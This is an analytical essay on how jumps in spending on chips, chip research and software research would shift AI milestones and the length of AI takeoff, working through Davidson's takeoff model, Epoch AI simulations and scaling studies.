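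The example fixes the speed of growth in each phase, so extra compute does not make research faster. It also ties that speed to AI's capability, which is reasonable for automated research but less so for chip factories and power stations, whose construction depends more on elapsed time. If growth instead depended only on the date, it might run at one order of magnitude a year until year 2, two a year until year 4 and ten a year after that. A tenfold jump at the outset would then bring the start of takeoff forward by a year but full automation by only six months, so takeoff would last two and a half years instead of two. Real growth depends on both capability and time, so an early jump probably moves the later dates by less than the table shows.

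### Scaling up early leaves less room later

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* notes that early spending can also lengthen takeoff by removing the room for a sudden scale-up. If a single buyer suddenly made the largest training run a hundred times bigger, AI could pass through much of takeoff at once. This cannot happen if training runs are already that large before AI reaches the starting point of takeoff.

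His own simplified estimates indicate the size of the effect. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, effective compute grows by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year after wake-up, excluding AI's own contribution and any rise in the share of the world's chips used for the largest run. Raising that share adds one order of magnitude. If this happens during takeoff, growth at the yearly rate has to cover only three of the four orders of magnitude in the gap, and takeoff lasts 7.5 years. If a government has already concentrated the chips before takeoff, that growth has to cover all four, and takeoff lasts ten years.

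In this calculation, takeoff starts 2.5 years earlier but full automation arrives on the same date, because the early scale-up only moves one order of magnitude from inside the gap to before it. In practice, full automation would probably come a little earlier too, because useful AI would have been helping with research for longer. These growth rates are out of date, but the logic does not depend on them.

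The argument applies to anything that can happen only once, such as merging the labs' computing resources or raising spending to a fixed ceiling. It does not apply to chips that nobody would otherwise have made. Davidson does not conclude that early scale-up is wise, because it might draw the attention of investors and governments and bring AI forward by many years, leaving less time for safety work.

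The danger of a sudden crossing depends on the size of the gap. On a log scale, a tenfold jump covers a quarter of a gap of four orders of magnitude. It covers all of a gap of one order of magnitude, so takeoff would then last about as long as it takes to train one model.

Davidson's case for such a small gap starts with brain size. He estimates that having a 10% larger brain raises a person's IQ by about 4.5 points. If that relationship held over a much wider range, a tenfold larger brain would add about 110 points, enough to go from being unable to do most jobs to being able to do nearly all of them. Training a tenfold larger AI model takes between 10 and 100 times as much compute, which suggests a gap of one or two orders of magnitude.

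The comparison's weakness, he acknowledges, is that AI is far better at some tasks than at others, so it can take over many jobs while still failing at the rest. Comparing language models suggests a wider gap. GPT-3 took roughly 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that AI would need about two more improvements of that size to cross the gap, or about five orders of magnitude more effective compute.

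### Does ability follow the logarithm of compute?

The rule for dates holds whenever effective compute grows exponentially and more of it means more ability. It doesn't require the usual assumption that ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether new capabilities will grow linearly or exponentially as effective compute grows tenfold each year. The answer would change how much AI improves in the ten months that a jump saves, but not the number of months saved.

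The logarithm matters more for placing the thresholds, and it has reasonable support. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. Ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, even though they assumed nothing about how ability depends on compute or time.

Their numbers also give a direct estimate of the time a jump saves, with no need to measure algorithmic progress separately. Within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, the algorithms stayed the same, and ten times the compute added about 0.39 points of ability. The best available models gained 0.55 points a year. A tenfold jump therefore saves about eight months, with a range from six months, using the generation where compute helped least, to ten, using the one where it helped most.

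An estimate based on time horizons is nearly the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, which is about one and a half doublings. Tadepalli gives a doubling time of four to seven months for frontier models, so the jump would bring progress forward by 6 to 11 months. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates include Llama 3.1, and each uses only a handful of models.

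*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to the best benchmark scores that models reach with a given amount of compute, so a tenfold jump in compute adds very little near the bottom or top of a benchmark. It also finds that models fresh from pre-training (the long first stage, in which they learn from huge amounts of text) often score lower than smaller ones, and that the best score rises reliably with compute only after further training. A government that paid for one enormous pre-training run might therefore see little benefit at first. The paper also separates benchmark performance into several underlying factors and finds that only one of them clearly rises with pre-training compute. If a milestone depends on the other factors, more compute may not bring it forward at all.

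AI ability might also appear suddenly at some threshold. Davidson gives about a 6% probability to a large discontinuity near human level, meaning more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate in one step. The rule would still give the correct date for the threshold. But a spending jump that left AI just short of the threshold would seem to have had no effect, while a slightly larger one could take AI through most of takeoff at once.

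### Data, buildings and training time

A larger training run needs more data as well as more chips. Under the most widely used recipe, developers increase model size and training data in equal proportion, so ten times the compute requires about 3.2 times as much data, and a hundred times the compute requires ten times as much.

Extra compute can improve a model less when the training data does not grow with it. Meta trained all three Llama 3.1 models, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same collection of text. When Whitfill and colleagues plotted time horizon against compute, the curve flattened at the top. A straight line fitted better after they replaced each model's compute with the smaller amount that would have achieved the same result with the ideal balance of model size and data. Davidson's model leaves out data. Developers can generate more data with AI, as Genewein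 and colleagues expect, but this also uses compute.

Data centres also take time to build, about two years for one that draws a gigawatt, Epoch AI estimates. Money approved today for new sites would therefore not affect milestones in the next two years. In the three-phase illustration, a tenfold jump approved at the outset would arrive in year 2.1, after takeoff had begun. It would save six months instead of a year and would not bring forward the start of takeoff.

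The right-hand columns of the first table are largely theoretical because training takes time. Saving five weeks matters little if the larger run takes three months. Once effective compute is growing by ten orders of magnitude a year, better algorithms could overtake a big training run before it finishes.

### Forecasts with slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues ask the same question in reverse: how much later would AI reach given time horizons if compute grew more slowly? In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only through experiments, which also need compute. If compute grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast too, and so the horizon grows at half its former rate. (They set aside the possibility that AI researchers could sustain progress without more compute.)

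One projection uses OpenAI's own forecast of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. In that projection, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if past growth continued. For AI that completes such tasks 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require happens after growth slows.

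In a variation where human researchers also contribute to algorithms, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. In another, the returns to compute diminish, as the flattening at the top of the curve might suggest. The delays then become much longer, increasing from two years to seven for week-long tasks.

One-off spending is an expensive way to make up for slower growth. Suppose compute is growing fivefold a year and a milestone is four years away. If the growth rate, measured in orders of magnitude, then halves, a government would have to multiply compute about 25-fold at the outset to keep the original date.

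Their model also implies that a lasting jump saves more than the ten months estimated above, because ten times as much compute for experiments would gradually produce better algorithms too. If all algorithmic progress depends on compute in this way, a tenfold jump eventually saves the time compute alone would have taken to grow tenfold, which is 17 months at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason to expect a larger saving. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team removed innovations from small models one by one and found that those innovations could account for less than a factor of ten. Most of the rest seems to come from improvements worth more at larger scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language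 models, was about 8 times as efficient as its predecessor at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one.

So some apparent algorithmic progress may come from running the same algorithms with more compute, and to that extent the usual estimates of g count the growth of compute twice. If all measured algorithmic progress were of this kind, g would be 0.7, and a tenfold jump would again save 17 months. This figure is better read as an upper limit, because the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters and the results for larger models are extrapolations. The period covered also ends before the reasoning models of late 2024, which Ho and colleagues regard as a notable algorithmic advance.

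## What extra research spending adds, and how long it takes

Extra money can also pay for research into better algorithms and chips. This raises effective compute more slowly than buying chips does, because one year's research is small compared with all the research already done. With Davidson's 2023 values, doubling the budget for software research makes algorithms about 1.6 times as efficient after three years as they would otherwise have been, and 2.4 times as efficient in the end. These figures assume that people still do nearly all the research.

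### The research equation

Takeoff models usually describe research with the semi-endogenous growth model, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In this model, progress comes from research effort, but steady progress requires ever more of it because ideas get harder to find. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

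where A is the level of the technology (algorithmic efficiency, say, or FLOP per dollar), I is the research input per year and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder as the technology improves, and λ is the parallelisation exponent.

Adding up progress over time turns this into a relationship between technology and the stock of past research, K:

$$A \propto K^{r}, \qquad K = \int I^{\lambda}\,dt, \qquad r = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

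Each doubling of the research stock therefore doubles the technology r times. Davidson's central values for r are 1.25 for software and 5.2 for chips, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 74% more research than the one before, while each doubling of FLOP per dollar takes only 14% more.

### How a jump feeds through

Suppose that yearly research input has long grown at a rate g. (This is the growth rate of research input, not of effective compute.) A government then multiplies the input by M, and it goes on growing at the same rate from the higher level. Each later year now adds M^λ times as much to the stock as it would have done, but the research from before the jump stays as it was. After t years, the stock divided by what it would otherwise have been is

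$$M^{\lambda} - (M^{\lambda} - 1)\,e^{-\lambda g t}$$

This starts at 1 and approaches M^λ as the old research becomes a negligible part of the total. The technology rises with the r-th power of the stock, so the full gain is M^(λr).

The table shows the effect of doubling the research budget with Davidson's 2023 values and λ set to 1. Yearly input grows 20% a year for software and 5% for chips.

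| Time since the budget doubled | Algorithmic efficiency | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 years | 1.6 times | 2.0 times |
| 10 years | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| 20 years | 2.4 times | 13 times |
| In the end | 2.4 times | 37 times |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. At 5% annual growth, spending on chip research takes 14 years to double, so doubling the budget eventually puts chip technology 14 years ahead of schedule. At Davidson's rate of progress, 14 years gives the 37-fold gain. In general, multiplying the budget by M eventually gives a lead of ln(M)/g years, where g is the growth rate of spending, whatever the values of r and λ. But the lead takes decades to build up, and it may never reach its full size, because Davidson's full model lowers r as chips approach physical limits.

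In the table, the gain after three years is 0.2 orders of magnitude for software and 0.3 for chips. If effective compute grows by 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, those gains equal about two and three months of growth, respectively. Doubling the compute in the largest training run also adds about three months of growth, but the benefit comes as soon as the chips are running.

The gain from a temporary increase in research shrinks gradually as ordinary research catches up. If a government doubled software research for one year and then let it return to its old path, algorithms would be 23% more efficient at the end of that year than they would otherwise have been. Five years later, they would be 8% more efficient.

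### Raising the budget gradually

The delay is much longer if spending only starts to grow faster. If growth in yearly spending on chip research rises from 5% to the 17% that Davidson expects after wake-up, the cumulative stock takes about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year, according to his summary for Open Philanthropy. By the equation above, it takes about 17 years to pass 15%. FLOP per dollar would keep doubling about every three years at first, and would eventually double every nine months.

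A one-time jump in spending avoids much of this delay. Doubling the yearly budget immediately raises the growth of the stock from 5% to 10%, but growth then drifts back towards 5% unless the budget also starts to grow faster. After three years, doubling the budget has made FLOP per dollar 97% higher than it would have been, while raising budget growth from 5% to 17% has made it only 16% higher. The faster budget growth takes almost ten years to catch up.

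In principle, a government could remove the delay. If it multiplied yearly spending on chip research by 3.4 and spending then grew at 17% a year, the stock would grow at 17% from the first day. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts semiconductor research at about $70 billion a year, so this would cost about $170 billion extra in the first year, less than an Apollo-sized budget. Davidson worries that his model is too conservative because it leaves out this kind of jump, which he thinks could significantly shorten takeoff.

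### How good the estimates of r are

Davidson estimates r by dividing the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of cumulative research. For chips, this gives 7.1 between 1970 and 2008 and 4.3 between 2008 and 2018. The decline suggests that money spent on chip research now buys less progress than it used to, even after allowing for the slower growth of research. His central value of 5.2 comes from graphics processors between 2006 and 2022.

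The software estimate is much weaker. The computing needed to match an early image-recognition system halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020, which means efficiency grew at a rate of 52% a year. Davidson estimated that research input grew 20% a year, based on the number of people publishing computer-vision papers, weighted by salary. Dividing the first rate by the second gave him about 2.5. He then halved the result, because researchers can test ideas on images quickly and may make slower progress towards AI that can do every cognitive task. His uncertainty range is 0.8 to 5.

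If λ is below 1, dividing one growth rate by the other gives r multiplied by λ, not r alone. Some economists call this product the return to research, or even r. According to *GATE*, Erdil and colleagues found values of around 1.25 for the product in several kinds of software, including computer vision and computer chess.

A newer estimate of the return is slightly lower, at 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. It bases the figure for research effort on evidence that staff numbers at the leading laboratories grow two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips grows 3.3-fold. The result depends heavily on the measure of algorithmic progress. Among the estimates the paper lists, tenfold a year would raise the return to 2.1, while 1.5-fold, a figure for small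 models, would lower it to 0.4.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates returns for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The ranges are wide, running from below 1 to above it, and Ho and Whitfill consider the data on both research inputs and outputs very imperfect.

Returns to research are hard to estimate partly because it is unclear whose research to count. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a young field, the number of people on the leading projects can grow much faster than the number in the field as a whole. If the narrower group is the right measure, the same technical progress took a larger increase in effort, so the returns are lower. Progress can also be uneven. The chess program Stockfish improved steadily for years, then jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks.

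The growth rate that Cunningham and colleagues use matters as much as their estimate of the return. If research input triples every year, research done before a jump in spending soon becomes a small part of the stock. Doubling the input then makes algorithms 1.67 times as efficient after one year, with λ at 1, and twice as efficient in the end. That eventual lead is worth less than eight months of software progress, compared with three and a half years at Davidson's 20% growth rate. Extra money therefore takes effect sooner in a fast-growing field, but puts it ahead by less time.

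### How much research can happen in parallel

If past data fix the product of r and λ, a lower λ implies a higher r. Davidson notes that assuming researchers get in each other's way lengthens the wait for the gain from a jump but does not reduce the eventual gain. The next table shows this for a tenfold jump in software research. The middle columns use Davidson's values (20% growth and a return of 1.25), and the last two use Cunningham and colleagues' values (input that triples every year and a return of 1).

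| λ | Davidson: after 3 years | Davidson: in the end | Cunningham and colleagues: after 3 years | Cunningham and colleagues: in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 times | 18 times | 9.7 times | 10 times |
| 0.4 | 2.4 times | 18 times | 6.4 times | 10 times |
| 0.2 | 1.5 times | 18 times | 3.5 times | 10 times |

For a milestone three years away, λ can therefore matter more than the long-run return. At today's growth rate of effective compute, a 6.4-fold gain in efficiency equals about nine months of growth, and a 1.5-fold gain equals about two months.

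Most published estimates of λ are low. GATE uses 0.4 for software, although one of its calculations uses 0.14. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists eight sets of estimates for whole economies, mostly from studies of patents. Nearly all fall between 0.1 and 0.5, but one range reaches 0.85. Erdil and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research input. A tenfold increase in research at first raises the rate of progress 2.5-fold if λ is 0.4, but only 1.6-fold if it is 0.2.

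None of this evidence is about AI laboratories, and some of it may be biased downwards. Changes in patent law alter the number of patents for reasons unrelated to research, which can make progress look less responsive to effort than it is. The data often cannot even rule out a λ of zero. Erdil and colleagues report that in many cases no measure of research input significantly improves the equation's fit. Research effort may still matter, but we can learn little from the historical record about what would happen if it suddenly changed.

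Estimates specific to AI are hardly firmer. One commenter complained that *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gave no justification for its estimate of diminishing returns to parallel work.

A crash programme might do worse than the published values of λ suggest. Those values come mostly from research that expanded over years, which gave universities time to train people and laboratories time to find useful work for them. A tenfold increase within a year would not allow that time. On the other hand, a well-run programme could fund separate approaches to the same problem and share the results, whereas competing companies now keep their methods secret and repeat each other's work. It is unclear which effect would be larger, but the shortage of trained people seems more certain for the first year or two.

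### Hiring and pay

Davidson looked for precedents when he estimated how fast chip research could grow. The growth rates below are continuous, as he gives them.

| Research spending | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| US space research | 1954–1966 | 36% |
| Nvidia | 2016–2021 | 19% |
| US civilian research | 1950–1966 | 17% |
| ASML, which makes chip-making machines | 2016–2021 | 17% |
| US defence research | 1950–1962 | 15% |

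Even space research, which started from a small base, took more than six years at this pace to grow tenfold. Davidson settled on 17% growth for chip research and would be surprised by anything above 35%. He expected recruits to come from finance, physics and other parts of materials science. He chose 25% for software because the field was smaller and already growing faster than chip research.

Covid-19 research is the best precedent for a sudden change. The number of papers on the disease rose almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020. Davidson took this as a sign that scientists can and will change fields quickly, but he doubted that newcomers added nearly as much value as existing experts. The number of papers is also a poor measure of progress, since people can publish on a new subject long before they are good at it.

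The growth of AI laboratories suggests that 25% was too low for software, at least at the frontier. But a laboratory can double its staff by hiring from competitors, and a national programme that did this would add little to the world's research. The date of a milestone depends on how much useful research increases overall, or at the leading project if the programme concentrates talent there.

When researchers' pay rises, spending grows faster than real research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate growth in real effort by subtracting growth in input prices from growth in spending. They note that no ready-made price index suits AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly while wages do not. Correcting for wages may not be enough, because the next researcher hired may also be less productive than the average one, as Erdil and colleagues note.

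For example, suppose a government doubles a research budget that goes entirely on salaries. If pay rises by 25%, the new budget pays for 1.6 times as many researchers. If the newcomers are half as productive as the existing staff, research input rises only 1.3-fold. With Davidson's values for software, efficiency eventually rises 1.4-fold, compared with 2.4-fold if research input had doubled.

Researchers also need chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, a 1% increase in an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If the same share holds for research as a whole, doubling the number of researchers without adding compute would raise research effort by about 26%. To get the full benefit, a programme would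 also have to buy compute for experiments, and would then face the same shortages of memory and packaging as one buying chips for training.

These limits matter because the same annual budget multiplies research spending far more than compute spending. An extra $244 billion would raise the capital spending of the four largest American companies by a third, but it would increase spending on chip research, which Davidson puts at $70 billion, about 4.5-fold. A tenfold increase would bring chip research spending to $700 billion, about a third of his figure for all research worldwide. A shortage of people would limit the programme long before spending reached that level.

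### From a better design to working chips

A new algorithm can be used in the next training run, while a better chip design must first be manufactured. Davidson's full model includes a delay between hardware research and the production of leading chips, because manufacturers may have to upgrade their factories or build new ones. The first table leaves out this delay when it shows FLOP per dollar doubling after three years. With a two-year delay, the gain after three years would be about 1.3-fold, the amount that one year of extra research produces. The new chips would also make up only part of the installed stock at first.

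The delay depends on what the research is for. Engineers can adapt chips to AI within an existing manufacturing process, and Davidson thinks spending on this narrower work is probably the better guide to short-term progress. He guessed it came to only a few billion dollars a year, so a government could multiply it many times with a small part of an Apollo-sized budget. New ways of computing draw on a much wider field, including materials science and electronics, and take longer to reach production. His model treats all semiconductor research as one pool, so it may underestimate what money can do for AI chips in the first few years and overestimate what it can do later.

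## What the Full Takeoff Model shows about spending

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model combines chip purchases, chip research, software research and the work that AI does itself in one simulation. With his best guesses from 2023, takeoff lasts about five years. Without AI's help, the same progress would take about 12 years with similar budget growth.

### Budgets after wake-up

Before wake-up, spending on chip research grows by about 4% a year and spending on software research by about 20%. Wake-up, when faster growth begins, occurs once AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks (a footnote in Open Philanthropy's published summary gives 3%). The table gives the new continuous growth rates and the ranges that the *Takeoff speeds report* treats as plausible.

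| What grows | Growth per year | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on compute | 22% | 10–40% |
| Share of the world's compute in the largest run | about 75% | 55–450% |
| Chip research | 17% | 8–35% |
| Software research | 25% | 15–40% |

The summary describes the largest run's share of the world's compute as tripling each year, but the 72% annual rate it gives is only a doubling. At that rate, the share grows tenfold in about three years, then stops at a cap of roughly 10%.

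In Davidson's best-guess scenario, spending on chip research three years after wake-up is about 1.5 times what it would have been on the old path, and spending on software research is about 1.2 times. A large state programme that multiplied either budget tenfold would be far outside that scenario.

Raising the spending ceilings would have little effect on takeoff. Davidson caps the cost of the largest training run at about 1% of world GDP, but in most simulations AI can do all cognitive tasks before any run costs that much.

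### One step of the simulation

The simulation moves forward in short steps of time, each of which repeats the same sequence:

1. Calculate the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Read off the share of tasks that AI can perform. In the best guess, 10^30 effective FLOP is enough for about 1% of tasks, 10^32 for 20% and 10^36 for all of them.
3. Check whether there is enough compute to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks. There nearly always is, because training takes so much more compute than running the finished system.
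4. Combine the work of people and AI in software research, chip research and the wider economy.
5. Use the new research to improve algorithms and chips, add the year's chips to the stock, and raise the training budget in line with economic growth and the spending rules. The next step starts from there.

For software research, a simplified version of the fourth step is

$$I = L^{1-f}\,C^{f}$$

where I is research input, L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers and f is the share of research tasks that AI has taken over. When f is 0, people do everything, and when f is 1, AI does.

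The formula also indicates that as AI does more of the work, a state research budget gains less from hiring people and more from buying compute. Hiring ten times as many people multiplies research input by ten if AI does none of the work, by 3.2 if it does half and by only 1.3 if it does 90%. Running AI researchers on ten times as much compute multiplies input by 3.2 if AI does half the work and by 7.9 if it does 90%. In the full model, plentiful AI work compensates less well for scarce human work, so hiring more people remains more valuable than these figures suggest.

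Davidson estimates that automating half of all research tasks would raise yearly research input two- to eightfold. At least a doubling would come from people concentrating on the other half of the tasks, and the rest depends on how many AI researchers are running and how much the human tasks slow them down. Automating 20% of tasks would raise research input 1.2- to 2-fold, and automating 75% would raise it 4- to 60-fold. So by the middle of takeoff, AI could increase research input as much as a government would by multiplying the number of researchers several times.

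Chip research also needs laboratories and equipment, which AI cannot replace. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI workers with no extra equipment would speed up chip research about a hundredfold. Computing power for experiments similarly limits software research.

### Spending with and without automation

Davidson's simple calculation counts only human investment, as if nobody put AI systems to work. It gives a takeoff of about eight years.

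The full simulation is slower because it includes several delays, such as the time to put a new chip design into production. With automation switched off, it gives about 12 years in the summary and 14 in the longer report, compared with five when automation is on. The longer report makes the same comparison for other scenarios.

| Scenario | Years with automation | Years without |
|---|---|---|
| Early full automation, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 |
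| Middle case, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| Late full automation, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 |
| Middle case, every assumption favouring fast takeoff | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Middle case, every assumption favouring slow takeoff | 27.0 | 46.5 |

Automation shortens takeoff in every row, but the comparison doesn't fully separate its effect from that of spending. Davidson assumes that after wake-up, 10–20% of the world's compute quickly goes to AI systems doing software research. Someone has to pay for those chips, so the "with automation" column includes a large research budget that the other column leaves out.

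Davidson sums up the effect of automation as a speedup of about 2.5 times, and a small piece of arithmetic gives the same number. Let x be the distance left to full automation, falling from 1 to 0, and suppose that progress speeds up in proportion to 1/x. Takeoff begins at x = 0.8, when AI can do 20% of tasks. Covering the remaining distance takes

$$\int_0^{0.8} x\,dx = 0.32$$

units of time, compared with 0.8 if the speed had stayed at 1. The ratio is 2.5.

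The same arithmetic roughly estimates the effect of a spending jump during takeoff. A gap of four orders of magnitude in effective compute spans the distance of 0.8, so a tenfold jump covers 0.2, a quarter of it. How much time this saves in a takeoff that would otherwise last five years depends on when the jump comes.

| Tenfold jump comes | Time saved |
|---|---|
| At the start of takeoff | 2.2 years |
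| After one order of magnitude | 1.6 years |
| After two | 11 months |
| After three | 4 months |

An early jump saves seven times as much time as a late one because it skips the period when AI is least useful for research. The estimates in years are out of date, since effective compute now grows much faster than Davidson expected, but the proportions depend only on how progress speeds up.

### When automation overtakes investment

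Davidson also estimates when AI begins to add more to growth than rising human investment does. For software, he expects human research input to grow by 25% a year and the effective compute available for AI researchers by about 100%. AI's contribution to the growth of research input is the share of tasks it has automated times 100%, which passes 25% when AI has automated a quarter of tasks.

The result is nearly the same for chip research. Equipment accounts for 30% of the work, so AI contributes 0.7 × f × 100%, which exceeds 17% growth in human investment once f reaches about 0.25.

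The threshold for spending on chips is about 45%. In the model, AI affects this spending only by making the whole economy grow faster, and Davidson assumes that cognitive work accounts for half of economic output. AI therefore contributes 0.5 × f × 100%, which at the threshold roughly equals the 22% from investors' own decisions. He calls this calculation conservative because companies would probably direct AI towards making more chips first.

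These thresholds ignore bottlenecks from the tasks that people still do. Davidson suspects that about 35% is more realistic than 25% for software. But he assumes that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. When AI can automate 20% of all cognitive tasks, it might already be able to automate 40% of research tasks. If so, automation has overtaken human research investment by the time takeoff begins.

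The threshold depends on how fast budgets grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that staff numbers at leading laboratories grow two- to threefold a year, a continuous rate of 69–110%. Effective compute is growing almost elevenfold a year, a continuous rate of about 240%. At these rates, AI would overtake human investment in software research once it had automated between 29% and 46% of tasks. A government that made research teams grow faster would raise the threshold.

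In Davidson's model, extra money still has an effect at the threshold. He compares yearly growth rates, while a jump in state spending changes the level of spending. The effects of human investment and automation multiply, so if each doubles the input to chip research, the total input rises fourfold.

### The range of results

All these figures come from single scenarios. Epoch AI also ran the model 10,000 times, choosing a random value for each assumption. Half the time the value fell between Davidson's slow value and his best guess, and half the time between his best guess and his fast value. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and 80% lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

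The median is shorter than five years for two reasons. First, the simulations leave out parameter combinations that imply AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy. This lowers the typical gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median to about four years. Second, the simulations allow for the chance that research is much easier to automate than other work, which shortens the median by about another year.

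In these runs, when chip spending grows quickly, research budgets usually do too, and all of them tend to grow faster when full automation needs less compute. Davidson reasons that spending can rise faster from a low base. The runs with the fastest takeoffs therefore tend to combine high investment growth with a low compute requirement, which makes it hard to tell how much of the speed comes from spending.

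The median date for full automation is 2043, ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors with the same assumptions about training requirements. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, full automation comes in 2044, compared with 2050 in Bio Anchors. He estimates that help from earlier AI systems brings the date forward by about six years, and faster growth in training budgets by about two. Other changes, including a more demanding definition of the milestone, push the date back.

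The two years are Davidson's closest equivalent to a separate estimate of the effect of spending. In Bio Anchors, spending on the largest training run grows by only 3% a year after it reaches 1% of US GDP, while Davidson assumes it doubles about every three years for much longer. The gain comes from many years of extra growth, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a sudden jump. The six years also include some effect of spending, because earlier AI systems enlarge the economy, which then spends more on chips.

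### Which assumptions matter most

Davidson moved each assumption from its slow value to its fast one and kept the others at his best guess. He lists seven that affect the length of takeoff most, in this order:

1. the effective compute needed for full automation
2. the effective compute gap
3. how much of a yearly research increase goes to waste because people work in parallel
4. the returns to software research
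5. how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
6. how far unautomated tasks hold back research
7. how far longer thinking by AI can replace a larger training run

The list includes no investment growth rate, partly because Davidson is much less certain about the items at the top. His range for the gap is one to eight orders of magnitude, while his range for growth in chip spending is 10% to 40% a year.

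His simple calculation, which leaves out automation, gives a rough comparison. The next table accounts for the slow start in chip research and assumes the largest training run's share of compute can grow tenfold. With every assumption at its best-guess value, takeoff takes 7.5 years.

| Assumption changed | Slow end | Fast end |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of world spending on compute (10–40%) | 8.4 years | 6.4 years |
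| Growth of chip research (8–35%) | 8.4 years | 6.0 years |
| Growth of software research (15–40%) | 8.5 years | 6.3 years |
| All three together | 11.7 years | 4.8 years |
| Effective compute gap (8 to 1 orders of magnitude) | 15 years | 1.5 years |

Each growth rate on its own changes the duration by only about two years, which is consistent with Davidson leaving these rates off his list, but together they change it by seven years. A state programme would probably raise several budgets at once, so testing one rate at a time understates how much it could change the duration.

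The largest run gains one order of magnitude here however fast its share grows, as long as the share reaches its cap before takeoff ends. Faster growth only brings that gain sooner. In the full model, an early rise also gives more capable AI longer to help with research.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's work objects to the method behind the ranking. Changing one assumption while keeping the rest at their defaults can mislead if its effect depends on the others. For example, growth in spending on the largest run matters far more when the gap is small. The reviewer asks for averages over many settings of the other assumptions and for tests that change two assumptions at once. Epoch AI calls its own sensitivity analysis "superficial".

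The list also ranks effects on how long takeoff lasts, not when it happens, so a budget increase that moved every date by the same amount would show no effect.

### Takeoffs of under a year

Takeoff can be fast without rapid automation. In the scenario where every assumption favours speed, takeoff lasts 0.9 years even with automation switched off. Davidson traces most takeoffs of under a year to a small gap combined with plenty of room to expand the largest training run. The other main cause is that AI has already automated much of AI research by the time takeoff begins.

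His best guess is that the largest training run's share of the world's compute grows by about 75% a year, but he thinks a determined effort could conceivably multiply it a hundredfold in one year. The crossing times below use his initial growth rates for everything else and assume no help from AI.

| Gap | Share grows 75% a year | Share grows a hundredfold in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One order of magnitude | 18 months | 5 months |
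| Two orders of magnitude | 35 months | 10 months |

The figures in the right-hand column apply only if the largest training run starts with a small share of the world's compute. Davidson expected the room for growth in that share to shrink to one or two orders of magnitude by 2030, as companies spent more on training.

Such takeoffs are more likely if full automation needs little more compute than today's largest training runs. The compute gap between the start of takeoff and full automation then can't be large, and takeoff starts while the largest run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so later runs can use many more. When Epoch AI repeated the simulations with a median requirement of 10^31 effective FLOP instead of 10^36, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

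### What a jump would change

Davidson writes that his model "makes hacky assumptions about how investments change" before and after wake-up. All the budgets start to grow faster when AI passes a single threshold, regardless of who pays. The model doesn't represent funders weighing costs against the benefits they expect.

More important for state spending, the model's budgets change their growth rates but never jump. Davidson worries that this omission makes the modeled takeoff too slow. His simple calculation roughly estimates the effect of a jump, assuming that wake-up and the jump both come at the start of takeoff and that AI gives no help.

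| One-time jump | Takeoff lasts |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5 years |
| Chip research doubles | 6.0 years |
| Ten times as many chips for the largest run | 5.2 years |
| Chip research rises 3.4-fold | 4.9 years |

The last row shows the increase that removes the delay in chip research. It shortens takeoff slightly more than a tenfold increase in chips does and costs far less. But these are upper estimates, because they leave out manufacturing delays, the shortage of researchers and the fall in returns as chips approach physical limits.

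Automation would reduce the number of years gained, since AI would soon be speeding up chip research anyway. Even so, the calculation supports Davidson's worry. The low ranking of investment growth reflects the gradual changes he tested, so it does not show that a jump would have little effect.

### Objections to the model

The reviewer's most serious complaint is that Davidson estimates the gap by averaging several lines of evidence, including human brain size and AI progress within a single game. The reviewer argues that most of these give only a lower limit, because some kinds of work are far harder for AI than others, so the highest lower limit should count most. A wider gap would slow takeoff, leaving more time for spending to affect it. Davidson still gives brain comparisons some weight, because wide gaps are hard to reconcile with how quickly human ability rises with brain size.

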